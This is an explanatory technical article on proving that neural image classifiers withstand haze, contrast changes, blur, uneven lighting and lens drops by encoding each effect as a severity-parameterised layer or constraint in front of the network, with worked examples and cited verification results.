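# Proving that image classifiers withstand haze, blur and other environmental changes by joining a perturbation model to the network

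## What a robustness proof says about an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, for example a camera frame to "50 km/h sign" or "80 km/h sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled pictures. Engineers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of pictures in a test collection that it labels correctly. But a vehicle's camera will deliver pictures that no test collection holds, such as the same signs in haze, out of focus, or in poor light. Neural network verification, a branch of computer science, tries to prove mathematically that a network labels some of those pictures correctly. A successful proof covers every picture in a precisely described set, including pictures that nobody has taken. The proof's usefulness depends heavily on how closely that set resembles the pictures the camera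 will take.

### From pixels to a margin

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A grey picture 28 pixels wide and 28 high is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072, because each pixel needs a red, a green and a blue value. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verification paper, uses these two sizes as its standard examples, though both are tiny compared with a phone photo.

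The network passes this list through a series of layers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early and influential method for proving properties of networks, describes the most common kind. Each number in a layer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before, plus a constant, passed through the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Training fixes the weights and constants. The last layer normally leaves out the ReLU and produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Without the ReLU functions, each score would be a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, which is easy to analyse. Proofs are hard because each ReLU adds a kink.

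Robustness proofs need something finer than right or wrong. Write f_j(x) for the score that network f gives to class j on picture x, and c for the correct class. The margin is the correct score minus the best score among the other classes:

margin(x) = min over j ≠ c of ( f_c(x) − f_j(x) )

The margin is positive exactly when the network classifies x correctly. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) define the verification problem as proving that the smallest margin over a set of pictures is above zero.

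A simple example network takes a picture with two pixels, x₁ on the left and x₂ on the right, and identifies which is brighter. The first layer computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the last layer outputs h₁ as the score for "left" and h₂ as the score for "right". For the dark picture (0.3, 0.2), the scores are 0.1 and 0, so the network correctly outputs "left" with a margin of 0.1. For any picture, the margin of "left" over "right" is x₁ − x₂.

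### The query

Local robustness is the property that one given picture keeps its correct class under every change in a stated set. If I is the set of changed pictures, the standard query reads:

for every x in I, f_c(x) > f_j(x) for all j ≠ c

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes this in the terms of ordinary software verification. The precondition is that the input belongs to I, and the postcondition is that the required class has the highest score in the output.

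Local robustness covers only a small region around one picture. Ideally one would prove that the network recognises every picture of a 50 km/h sign, but nobody can define that set mathematically. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the usual substitute is a small region around each picture in a collection that people have already labelled. A proof about one photograph therefore doesn't apply to another photograph of the same sign. Researchers try to prove robustness for each picture in a test set and report the certified accuracy, which is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

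Running the network on many changed pictures cannot replace the proof. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture can only stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, there are about 10 to the power 1,465 possible pictures. When a change varies continuously, there are infinitely many. Mohapatra and colleagues give the example of rotation, where an attacker could try a million angles between 0° and 90° and find that the network is right at both 30° and 30.00009°, yet it could still be wrong at some angle in between.

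### Proved, refuted or undecided

A verifier is a program that takes the network and the query and tries to answer the query for all of I at once. It normally looks for a picture in I on which some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. If it can show that no such picture exists, the network is robust on I. If it finds one, it returns that picture as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. It may also stop without an answer because it ran out of time or its calculation was too coarse. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines a verifier as a function with the values 1, −1 and 0 for these outcomes.

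*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines two terms that describe how far to trust a verifier's answers. A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if it always reaches a definite and correct answer, given enough time.

Many verifiers give up completeness for speed. They compute a range of scores that is larger than the exact range the pictures in I can produce, but certain to contain it. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the larger range, it also does everywhere in the exact one, so the proof is sound. If it doesn't, the failure may occur only at scores that no picture in I produces, so the verifier can only return "undecided" or refine its calculation and try again.

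Undecided cases are a lasting problem. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. The most recent large count comes from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on a yearly contest between verifiers. The contest's leading tool was given 60,000 robustness queries on six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5%. On the worst of the six networks, it ran out of time on 14%.

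Even if a verifier's algorithm is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. The contest gives 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "undecided", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. In its main track in 2026, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances and had one result that was wrong or lacked its counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 such results, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Five of the thirteen tools had none. A contest can catch only the errors that another tool or a known answer exposes, so Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built queries whose true answers they knew in advance. They found an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers.

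### The pixel box

We have not yet specified the set I. It is usually a pixel box, which is a set of pictures in which each pixel value varies independently between a lower and an upper limit. In the most common version, every value may move up or down from its original value by at most the same amount r, the radius. (Most papers write ε for the radius, but the work on haze and blur uses that letter for the strength of the effect.) Geometrically, the set is a box with one dimension per pixel value, so it has 3,072 dimensions for the small colour picture.

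For the two-pixel network and the picture (0.3, 0.2), the worst change within the box lowers the left pixel by r and raises the right one by r, which cuts the margin from 0.1 to 0.1 − 2r. With r = 8/255, or about 0.031, the worst margin is still about 0.037, so the network is robust. With r = 0.06, the box contains the picture (0.24, 0.26), which is a counterexample because the network classifies it as "right".

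Radii in published work are small, typically between 1/255 and 8/255, or one to eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale. They grew out of research on adversarial examples, pictures altered almost invisibly to fool a network, for which small, independent changes are a sensible model. Even at these sizes, proofs are hard to obtain. Ladner and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using networks trained specifically to be provable. One network at radius 2/255 classifies 83.5% of the test pictures correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A second, trained for radius 8/255, classifies 57.2% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

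### Why the box fits weather badly

In the simplest model, haze blends every pixel towards the haze's colour by the same fraction. If a dark photograph of a road sign has pixel values between 0.2 and 0.3, and white haze moves each pixel 40% of the way to white, a value of 0.2 rises to 0.52 and a value of 0.3 rises to 0.58. Every pixel therefore changes by about 0.3. Robustness proofs usually cover changes of at most 0.004 to 0.031 per pixel. A proof for the largest of these limits covers this haze only up to a blend of about 4%, beyond which the darkest pixels change by more than the limit.

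Widening the box to include the hazy photograph requires a radius of 0.32, which lets every pixel take any value from 0 to at least 0.52. The box then contains every picture made only from the darker half of the scale, including a dim photograph of a different road sign, a plain grey card and random speckle. No classifier that can tell dim signs apart will give them all the same answer, so the verifier will return a valid counterexample, but it will be a picture that haze could never have produced.

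Haze moves the pixels together, whereas the box lets each one vary independently. In the two-pixel picture, haze that blends both values by a fraction ε towards white shrinks the margin from 0.1 to 0.1 × (1 − ε), which is positive for every ε below 1. At ε = 0.4 the picture is (0.58, 0.52) and the answer is still "left". The network therefore withstands any haze short of a complete white-out, although it fails on a box of radius 0.06.

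Real pictures show the same mismatch. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) compares a handwritten digit with two altered copies. The brightened copy is easy to recognise, but its distance from the original is 17.16 by the box measure, which is the largest change in any one pixel. A copy with random noise is much harder to recognise, but its distance is only 16.02. A box wide enough to include the brightened copy therefore also includes the noisy one, and the classifier must give both the same answer to be proved robust.

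Robustness to blur is also hard to prove. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) describes an earlier attempt by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, who let each pixel range freely between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood. These ranges include every blurred version of the picture, but even with the smallest neighbourhood, three pixels by three, the method proved robustness for 30% of the pictures at best and none at worst, on small classifiers. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) points out that limits on pixel changes also cannot directly model a change of viewpoint, as when the camera moves.

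### Asking about severity instead

The alternative is to describe the haze or blur by its severity, a number ε that is 0 for no change and grows as the effect gets stronger. A perturbation model, written as a function g, takes the picture x and the severity ε and returns the changed picture. Joining g to the front of the network gives a composed model whose input is the severity. The query is then whether the network's margin on g(x, ε) stays positive for every ε from 0 to a chosen perturbation bound p.

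A natural source for p is the operational design domain, the stated conditions, such as weather, lighting and place, in which a system's makers intend it to work. A proof up to p can then become evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The United Nations rules for driverless vehicles apply to driving within a defined operational design domain, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case.

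Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) modelled changes in brightness, contrast, position and scale as extra layers in front of the classifier. Mohapatra and colleagues (2019) did the same for hue, saturation, lightness, brightness and contrast, and rotation, designing the layers so that an unmodified verifier built for pixel boxes could handle them. In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to outdoor conditions. They wrote haze, contrast change and blur each as a function of a single severity between 0 and 1, and aimed to find, for each picture, the severity at which a classifier begins to fail.

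## Haze, contrast and blur as functions of a severity number

DeepCert's three perturbation models each depend on a single severity ε, but a proof for every ε up to 0.5 is of little use to an engineer who doesn't know what road conditions 0.5 represents. For haze, ε can be calculated from physics, using the visibility in metres and the distance to the object. For contrast and blur, the conditions ε represents depend on the camera and partly on hand-chosen constants.

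### Haze

For haze of colour C, the formula is

x' = (1 − ε)x + εC

Here x is the pixel's original value, x' is its new value, and C is a colour, given as one number each for red, green and blue. At ε = 1 every pixel has the colour C. For smaller ε, the difference between any two pixels is (1 − ε) times its original size whatever C is, as it was for white haze in the two-pixel picture.

Paterson and colleagues call ε a "proxy" for haze density and don't connect it to anything a weather station measures. The standard law of scattering provides that connection, with one term for the light that fog removes and one for the light it adds.

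Each metre of uniform fog removes the same small fraction β of the light passing through it, so a share exp(−βd) of the light leaving an object d metres away reaches the camera. Meteorologists call this the Bouguer–Lambert law and call β the extinction coefficient.

Fog droplets also scatter daylight into the camera's line of sight, which is why distant things look pale as well as faint. A thin slice of fog at distance s, with thickness ds, sends the light βC·ds towards the camera, and the share exp(−βs) of it arrives. Adding up all the slices between the camera and the object gives C(1 − exp(−βd)). The camera receives the sum of the two terms:

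x' = x·exp(−βd) + C(1 − exp(−βd))

This is the haze formula with ε = 1 − exp(−βd). The severity ε is the share of the object's own light that the fog has removed, and C is the colour of fog too thick to see through. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) used the same law to add fog to clear photographs of streets.

### From visibility to severity

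Weather reports give a visibility V in metres. In WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, the World Meteorological Organization bases its measure on the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives β = ln(20)/V, or about 3/V, and so

ε = 1 − exp(−3d/V)

For a road sign 20 m away, the severity ε is about 0.26 when visibility is 200 m, 0.45 at 100 m and 0.70 at 50 m. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 km, and at 1 km the same sign has an ε of only 0.06.

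The formula also converts p back into visibility. A proof up to p = 0.5 covers a sign 20 m away in any fog with a visibility of at least 87 m. If the sign is 40 m away, the same proof covers only visibilities of at least 173 m. A car that must read signs from 40 m in 100 m visibility needs a proof up to p = 0.70. We therefore cannot tell how much fog a bound on ε covers unless we know the distance.

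The factor of 3 depends on the 5% convention. According to WMO, Koschmieder proposed in 1924 that people can just make out a contrast of 2%, and others have proposed thresholds from 0.77% to 20%. With 2% the factor becomes 3.9, so at a stated visibility of 100 m the sign at 20 m would have a severity of 0.54 instead of 0.45. Automatic sensors use the 5% convention. The UK Met Office's *How we measure visibility* says their reading is usually close to, but not the same as, the visibility an observer judges from a distant object's contrast. WMO says the conversion holds for fog droplets but needs more care when rain, snow or blowing sand reduces visibility.

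Many robustness tests do not allow such a conversion. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested camera systems for cars at three levels of simulated fog, listed as density parameters of 0.3, 1.2 and 1.5 without a unit or a corresponding visibility. Readers therefore cannot compare those levels with a weather report or with a limit in an operational design domain.

### One severity for the whole picture

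In the scattering law, severity depends on distance, and a photograph usually shows objects at many distances. When visibility is 100 m, a sign 20 m away has a severity of 0.45 and a house 100 m away has a severity of 0.95. Applying a single ε of 0.45 to the whole picture leaves the house with 55% of its contrast when it should have 5%. The error is small in a tight crop around a sign, where nearly every pixel lies at the same distance, but large in a full frame from a car's camera, where a classifier could reach the correct answer by using background detail that real fog would hide.

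Giving each pixel i its own distance d_i, and therefore its own severity ε_i = 1 − exp(−βd_i), solves this. The single number β still controls the haze across the whole image, but distant pixels now lose more light than near ones. If the background is five times as far away as the sign, its severity is 1 − (1 − ε)⁵, where ε is the sign's severity, so the background has lost about half its light when the sign has lost only 13%.

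Simulating haze also requires the distance to each point in the scene. Sakaridis and colleagues measured these distances with a pair of cameras and had to fill large holes in the result. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, estimated them from single photographs with a neural network called Depth Pro. On a standard set of road scenes, its estimates were off by about 15% on average. For the sign at 20 m in 100 m visibility, a 15% error changes ε from 0.45 to about 0.40 or 0.50. Another method, which starts from laser measurements, was about three times as accurate on nearby objects, but it placed the sky 40 to 50 m away, so simulated fog would have left the sky far too clear.

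The law assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere, which Sakaridis and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. It also assumes one colour C for the whole scene, which they consider generally valid only in daytime.

The choice of C matters too. Mohamed and Huang analysed more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog and found an average fog colour of about 0.64 in one collection and about 0.85 to 0.88 in another, with red, green and blue nearly equal, so real fog is light grey. White fog (C = 1) brightens every pixel, whereas fog with C = 0.64 darkens a sign's white face (from 0.9 to 0.78 at ε = 0.45) and lightens its black digits (from 0.1 to 0.34). A proof for white fog does not cover this image.

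C could vary as well, but the formula would then multiply two unknowns, ε and C, which is awkward for a verifier. For grey fog, one can avoid this by treating the product a = εC as the second unknown and requiring it to lie between 0.64ε and 0.86ε, roughly the range that Mohamed and Huang measured. The foggy image is then (1 − ε)x + a, which contains no product of unknowns.

### Contrast

DeepCert's contrast formula is

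x' = (x − 0.5ε) / (1 − ε), clipped to the range 0 to 1

Clipping sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. Before clipping, the formula equals 0.5 + (x − 0.5)/(1 − ε), so it pushes every value away from mid-grey. This exactly reverses haze with a mid-grey colour.

Paterson and colleagues have in mind a camera with a fixed aperture, or a scene with an extreme range of light. Their formula stretches the contrast, making bright parts lighter and dark parts darker, as they note, although they also describe the contrast in such pictures as compressed. The picture loses detail in the shadows and highlights because every value below 0.5ε turns black and every value above 1 − 0.5ε turns white. At ε = 0.5, the values between 0.25 and 0.75 are spread over the full scale. At ε = 0.9, only those between 0.45 and 0.55 are. As ε approaches 1, the picture becomes pure black and white, and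 at ε = 1 the formula divides by zero.

The amount of detail lost at a given ε depends on the photograph. The dark sign from the previous section has pixel values between 0.2 and 0.3. At ε = 0.4 its darkest pixels are black and its brightest are at 0.17. From ε = 0.6 onwards the whole picture is black, and no classifier could read it. A photograph that uses the full range of pixel values would still show a rough shape at that severity. An average failure severity for contrast therefore depends on both how good the network is and how well the test pictures were exposed.

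Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, used a more flexible version on a prototype classifier from Airbus:

x' = μ + c(x − μ)

Here μ is a fixed grey level, which Elboher and colleagues set to a mean pixel value of 0.2585, and c is the gain. They let c range from 1 − γ to 1 + γ, with γ as high as 0.9, so their query covers both reduced and increased contrast. DeepCert's formula is the case μ = 0.5 and c = 1/(1 − ε), followed by clipping. Elboher and colleagues' formula has no clipping, so at c = 1.9 it gives a white pixel the value 1.67, which is outside the range a stored picture can hold.

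In the runway study, each pixel changes linearly with c, whereas in DeepCert's version it follows a curve in ε, with a kink where clipping begins. This difference matters for proof because, as Elboher and colleagues point out, verification algorithms typically support only linear operations. Of DeepCert's three effects, only haze is linear in ε, and it is the only one that Paterson and colleagues put through a verifier.

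### Blur

Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours. The value at row i and column j becomes a weighted average over a small square around it:

x'(i, j) = sum over k and l of α(k, l) · x(i + k, j + l)

The weights α add up to 1, so blurring changes edges and fine detail but leaves evenly coloured areas unchanged. In Gaussian blur, α(k, l) is proportional to exp(−(k² + l²)/(2σ²)), a bell-shaped curve whose width in pixels is σ. Paterson and colleagues make σ proportional to ε, so the amount of blur at ε = 0.5 depends on the constant of proportionality.

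In a 3×3 blur kernel, σ = 0.5 gives the centre pixel 62% of the weight. At σ = 1 the centre has 20%, and each of its eight neighbours has between 8% and 12%. With σ = 1, a black vertical line one pixel wide on a white background brightens from 0 to 0.55, while the columns on either side darken from 1 to 0.73. In a 32-pixel-wide image of a speed sign, the strokes of the digits can be this thin, and a modest blur may close the gap that distinguishes a 6 from an 8.

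Blur is linear in the original pixels but not in σ. Halfway between the two widths, at σ = 0.75, the centre weight is 30%, while a straight line from 62% to 20% would give 41%. Brückner and Lomuscio's method, covered in the next section, avoids this nonlinearity by using a different family of kernels (grids of weights).

σ describes how widely a point of light spreads on the sensor. An engineer can measure it for a given lens and focus error, but must then convert it to pixels in the classifier's input. Elboher and colleagues cut squares of 224 by 224 pixels from their runway footage and shrank them to 32 by 32. At that ratio, a spot 3.5 pixels wide in the original is about half a pixel wide in the network's input. The same lens fault can therefore be harmless for a classifier that receives shrunken images but serious for one that works at full resolution.

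*veriFIRE* (2026), a case study on an industrial wildfire detector, starts from a blur function supplied by the sensor's manufacturer, in which σ depends on how the sensor was made. A range of σ therefore represents the variation from one sensor to another.

### Brightness and uneven light

The simplest effect adds the same amount b to every pixel:

x' = x + b

Elboher and colleagues allowed b to reach 0.5 in either direction, half the distance from black to white. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, noticed that stored pixels take only whole-number levels from 0 to 255, so there are only 511 possible shifts, from −255 to 255. Testing all of them is as good as a proof for that photograph.

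Adding a constant to the pixel values is a fair way to model stray light falling evenly on the sensor. A longer exposure multiplies the light instead, and the brightness test of Zhuo and colleagues also multiplies, by factors of 1.3, 1.8 and 2.2. Haze, contrast and brightness all have the form x' = m·x + a before clipping, with the same m and a at every pixel in a colour channel.

Real light is rarely so even. One side of a sign may be in shade, and many lenses darken towards the corners. A bias field models this by letting m and a vary smoothly across the picture. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, define it as

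x'(i, j) = M(i, j) · x(i, j) + A(i, j)

where M and A are polynomials in the pixel's position. With u and v for the position as a fraction of the picture's height and width, a third-order M is the sum of m(s, t) · uˢ · vᵗ for s and t from 0 to 3. That makes 16 coefficients for M and another 16 for A. If m(0, 0) is 1 and all the others are 0, the picture doesn't change. The constant terms alone give uniform brightness and contrast changes. For a given photograph the pixel values and positions are known numbers, so the output is linear in all 32 coefficients.

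The idea comes from medical scanning, where faults in the magnetic equipment cause such gradients. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) introduced a verifier for this effect and applied it to networks with up to 6.5 million ReLU functions.

The coefficients are harder to interpret than a visibility because the same bound on them allows very different changes across the image. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) included a bias field problem with 16 parameters and a bound of 0.06. If each of the 16 coefficients of M may move by 0.06, M stays between 0.94 and 1.06 near the corner where u and v are 0, because only the constant term counts there. In the middle of the image it can range from 0.79 to 1.21. At the opposite corner all 16 terms count in full, so M can range from 0.04 to 1.96, making a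 pixel nearly black or almost doubling its value. A more meaningful bound would come from measurement, for instance by photographing an evenly lit white card and limiting M directly at each corner.

### Drops on the lens

Paterson and colleagues mention grease and water droplets as causes of blur, but their formula blurs the whole picture. They leave raindrops that affect only part of the picture to future work.

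A local effect needs parameters for its position as well as its strength. The wildfire sensor's blur function has four parameters, which are horizontal offset, vertical offset, spread and the intensity of the target. A drop on a lens needs at least two for position, one for size and one for strength, so ten drops need at least forty. Position is also an awkward parameter because a pixel changes abruptly when the edge of a drop crosses it.

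Pei and colleagues handled the simplest case, a patch of fixed size and content covering part of the picture, by trying every position. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels can go in 28 × 28 = 784 positions in a 32 by 32 picture. The same idea could work for drops. For a fixed position and size, the pixels under the drop can blend from the clear picture x towards a fixed blurred copy D, which makes the result linear in the strength ε. This would need a separate proof for every position and size, and a different D for every shape of drop.

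The table sets out the formulas and what an engineer would need to know to choose a bound for each.

| Effect | Formula | Parameters | Linear in the parameter? | What sets the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze, one distance | x' = (1 − ε)x + εC | 1, with C fixed | Yes | Lowest visibility V and longest distance d: p = 1 − exp(−3d/V) |
| Haze, a distance for each pixel | x' = (1 − ε_i)x + ε_i·C, with ε_i = 1 − exp(−βd_i) | 1 (β) | No | Lowest visibility: β up to 3/V |
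| Contrast, DeepCert's version | x' = (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), clipped to 0–1 | 1 | No | Range of light in the scene compared with what the sensor can record |
| Contrast, runway version | x' = μ + c(x − μ) | 1 (c), with μ fixed | Yes | The same, plus the faintest contrast expected |
| Brightness | x' = x + b | 1 | Yes, if nothing clips | Stray light reaching the sensor |
| Gaussian blur | Weighted average of neighbours, with σ proportional to ε | 1 | No | Size of the light spot, in pixels of the network's input |
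| Bias field, third order | x' = M·x + A | 32 | Yes, if nothing clips | Measured unevenness of the lighting or lens |
| One drop on the lens | x' = (1 − ε)x + εD under the drop, x elsewhere | At least 4 | Only in ε, with position and size fixed | Size, place and opacity of the drops expected |

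## Attaching the perturbation function to the network

A perturbation formula contains both the pixel values and the severity. A robustness query concerns one known photograph, however, so only the severity varies. Rearranging the haze formula shows this:

x' = x + ε(C − x)

For a given photograph and fog colour, x and C − x are fixed, so the hazy value is ε times a weight, C − x, plus a constant, x. A linear layer (a layer without ReLU functions) does the same arithmetic, so haze can be added as a linear layer in front of the classifier. The two together form the composed model.

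### Haze as a layer with one input

For a 32 by 32 colour photograph, the haze layer has a single input, ε, and 3,072 outputs, one for each pixel value. The weight of output i is C − x_i and its constant, or bias, is x_i. Building the layer takes one subtraction per pixel value and no training. The photograph is now part of the layer's weights and biases instead of the network's input, so each photograph needs its own layer, as does each fog colour.

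The verifier then has to cover the values of ε from 0 to p instead of a 3,072-dimensional box. This interval is a one-dimensional box, so a verifier built for pixel boxes can process it unchanged. In the space of all pictures, the interval corresponds to a straight line segment from the clear photograph towards a uniform image of the fog colour.

The layer itself does not make the proof harder. If the classifier's first layer computes Wx + b from a clear picture, it computes (Wx + b) + εW(C − x) from the hazy one. This is still a weighted sum, with ε as its only input, so the two layers merge into one and the composed model has exactly as many ReLU functions as the classifier.

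The wildfire study *veriFIRE* applies the same construction to a detector that Elbit Systems is developing for aircraft with infrared cameras. Its layer computes b + s·t, where the bias b is an image of the background, the weights t are the pattern of a small fire, and the input s is the fire's intensity. This reduces an input of 1,250 numbers to one. The team checked whether the detector's confidence at every intensity from 1 to 2 is at least as high as at intensity 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN finished all 2,011 queries in under five minutes each, proving the property in 1,134 and finding counterexamples in 877. A stronger fire can therefore make the detector less confident in 44% of the test cases. Any drop in confidence counts as a counterexample, so a counterexample is not necessarily a missed fire.

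### What a pixel box loses

A small example shows what the one-input layer gains. Suppose a network compares two pixels and answers "left" only if the left one is brighter by more than 0.15. Its margin is x₁ − x₂ − 0.15, which for the picture (0.8, 0.2) is 0.45. With white fog (C = 1), the haze layer gives

x₁' = 0.8 + 0.2ε

x₂' = 0.2 + 0.8ε

and the composed margin is 0.45 − 0.6ε. This is positive for every ε below 0.75, so the proof succeeds for any bound p below 0.75.

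If the verifier instead treats the pixels as independent, fog of severity up to p puts the left pixel anywhere between 0.8 and 0.8 + 0.2p and the right one anywhere between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.8p. The worst picture within these ranges has no fog on the left pixel and fog of severity p on the right one. Its margin is 0.45 − 0.8p, so the proof succeeds only for p below 0.5625. At p = 0.6 the verifier would return (0.8, 0.68) as a counterexample, although fog of severity 0.6 produces (0.92, 0.68), which the network classifies correctly.

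The standard pixel box is worse still, because it uses one radius for all pixels. The radius must be at least 0.8p to include the right pixel's change, which also lets the left pixel darken by 0.8p. The worst margin is then 0.45 − 1.6p, so the proof holds only up to p ≈ 0.28. For the same network and fog, and a sign 20 m away, the three limits correspond to visibilities of about 43 m, 73 m and 182 m.

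Attaching the layer does not guarantee the best of these results. If a verifier passes only lower and upper limits for each number from one layer to the next, the haze layer's outputs become two separate ranges, and the proof again stops at 0.5625. To get close to 0.75, the verifier must either track how each number depends on ε or split the range of ε into short pieces. The next section explains both.

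On real networks the gap is much larger. Mohapatra and colleagues compared Semantify-NN, their tool for inserting such layers, with both kinds of pixel box on 200 test pictures per network, trying to rule out a randomly chosen wrong class for each picture. The table gives the average change that each method proved harmless for a traffic-sign classifier with four layers of 256 neurons. The last column gives the average change at which a grid search found an actual failure, so no correct proof could cover a larger change.

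| Change in colour | Box, one radius for all pixels | Box, separate limits for each pixel | Inserted layer | Inserted layer, range cut into pieces | Failure found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (scale of 0 to 6) | 0.015 | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| Saturation (0 to 1) | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness (0 to 1) | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

With the better of the two boxes, the verifier can prove that the classifier withstands a lightness change of 0.005, which nobody would notice. With the inserted layer and a divided range, it can prove this for a change of 0.332, about a third of the way from black to white. Much of the gain comes from dividing the range, which is practical when there is only one input. Cutting one interval into 100 pieces takes 100 runs of the verifier, but halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values would produce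 2^3,072 pieces.

These colour layers aren't purely linear, so Mohapatra and colleagues built them from ReLU functions. Hue is a position on a colour wheel, with red at 0, green at 2 and blue at 4. As the hue h increases from 0, the red component stays at full strength until 1, falls to nothing at 2, stays there until 4, and is back at full strength from 5 onwards. Each of the four bends takes one ReLU:

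red(h) = 1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5)

Any effect whose graph consists of straight pieces can be written exactly in this way. Curved effects can also become layers, but the verifier must then enclose the curve between straight lines, and these bounds may be very loose. Rotation is an extreme case because each original pixel contributes to a given position in the new picture over only a small range of angles, so its weight is a narrow spike. With the rotation layer alone, the verifier proved the same traffic-sign network robust to rotations of 0.04° on average. Cutting the range into half-degree steps, and each step into 100 parts, raised this to 31.5°, close to the 33.4° at which the search found failures.

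### The same query written as constraints

DeepCert leaves the classifier as it is and describes the haze in the verifier's query. Paterson and colleagues used Marabou, a verifier that looks for numbers satisfying a list of constraints. Their query has variables for the picture that enters the classifier, for the class scores that come out, and for ε, with four groups of constraints:

1. The scores are what the classifier computes from the picture.
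2. ε lies between 0 and p.
3. Each pixel value equals (1 − ε)x + εC.
4. At least one wrong class scores as high as the correct class, or higher.

If no numbers satisfy all four, the classifier withstands haze up to p. If some do, they include the severity and the hazy picture on which the classifier fails.

In the two-pixel example, the second group is 0 ≤ ε ≤ p, the third is x₁' = 0.8 + 0.2ε and x₂' = 0.2 + 0.8ε, and the fourth is x₁' − x₂' − 0.15 ≤ 0. Substituting the third group into the fourth gives ε ≥ 0.75. With p = 0.7 there is no solution, which proves robustness. With p = 0.8, Marabou could return ε = 0.78 and the picture (0.956, 0.824), whose pixels differ by 0.132, less than 0.15.

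A haze layer and constraints express the same mathematical problem. The layer works with an unmodified verifier but requires a new network for every photograph. Constraints leave the network unchanged but require a verifier that accepts equations linking the network's inputs, so Paterson and colleagues had to extend Marabou.

Constraints can also describe sets that aren't boxes. In the previous section, grey fog of uncertain colour became (1 − ε)x + a, with a between 0.64ε and 0.86ε. A constraint solver can use those two limits directly. A verifier that accepts only a fixed lower and upper limit for each input must let a range from 0 to 0.86p, whatever ε is, so it must also cover pictures that gain the fog's light without losing any of their own.

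### Contrast, by changing the variable

DeepCert's contrast formula is curved in ε, so a linear layer can't reproduce it. But the severity can be measured on a different scale. With s = 1/(1 − ε), the formula before clipping becomes

x' = 0.5 + (x − 0.5)s

This is a linear layer with input s, weights x − 0.5 and bias 0.5. As ε rises from 0 to p, s increases continuously from 1 to 1/(1 − p), so proving robustness for all s in that range is the same as proving it for all ε from 0 to p. A bound of p = 0.5 becomes s ≤ 2, and p = 0.9 becomes s ≤ 10.

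Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 takes two ReLU functions:

clip(v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1)

For v = −0.3 this gives 0 − 0 = 0, for v = 0.4 it gives 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, and for v = 1.5 it gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Mohapatra and colleagues use the same two functions in their layer for brightness and contrast.

This adds 6,144 ReLU functions to the query for a small colour picture, but at least half of them have no effect. Stretching the contrast moves values above mid-grey towards white, so they never fall below 0, and values below mid-grey towards black, so they never exceed 1. Values between 0.5p and 1 − 0.5p don't reach either limit within the bound and need no ReLU. In the two-pixel picture, 0.8 reaches white and 0.2 reaches black, both at ε = 0.4. The margin rises from 0.45 to 0.85 as ε increases to 0.4 and then stays there, so the network withstands this effect at every severity below 1.

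After the change of variable, contrast can be written using only weighted sums and ReLU functions. Marabou handles both, so the contrast formula need not have stopped Paterson and colleagues from verifying contrast as well as haze.

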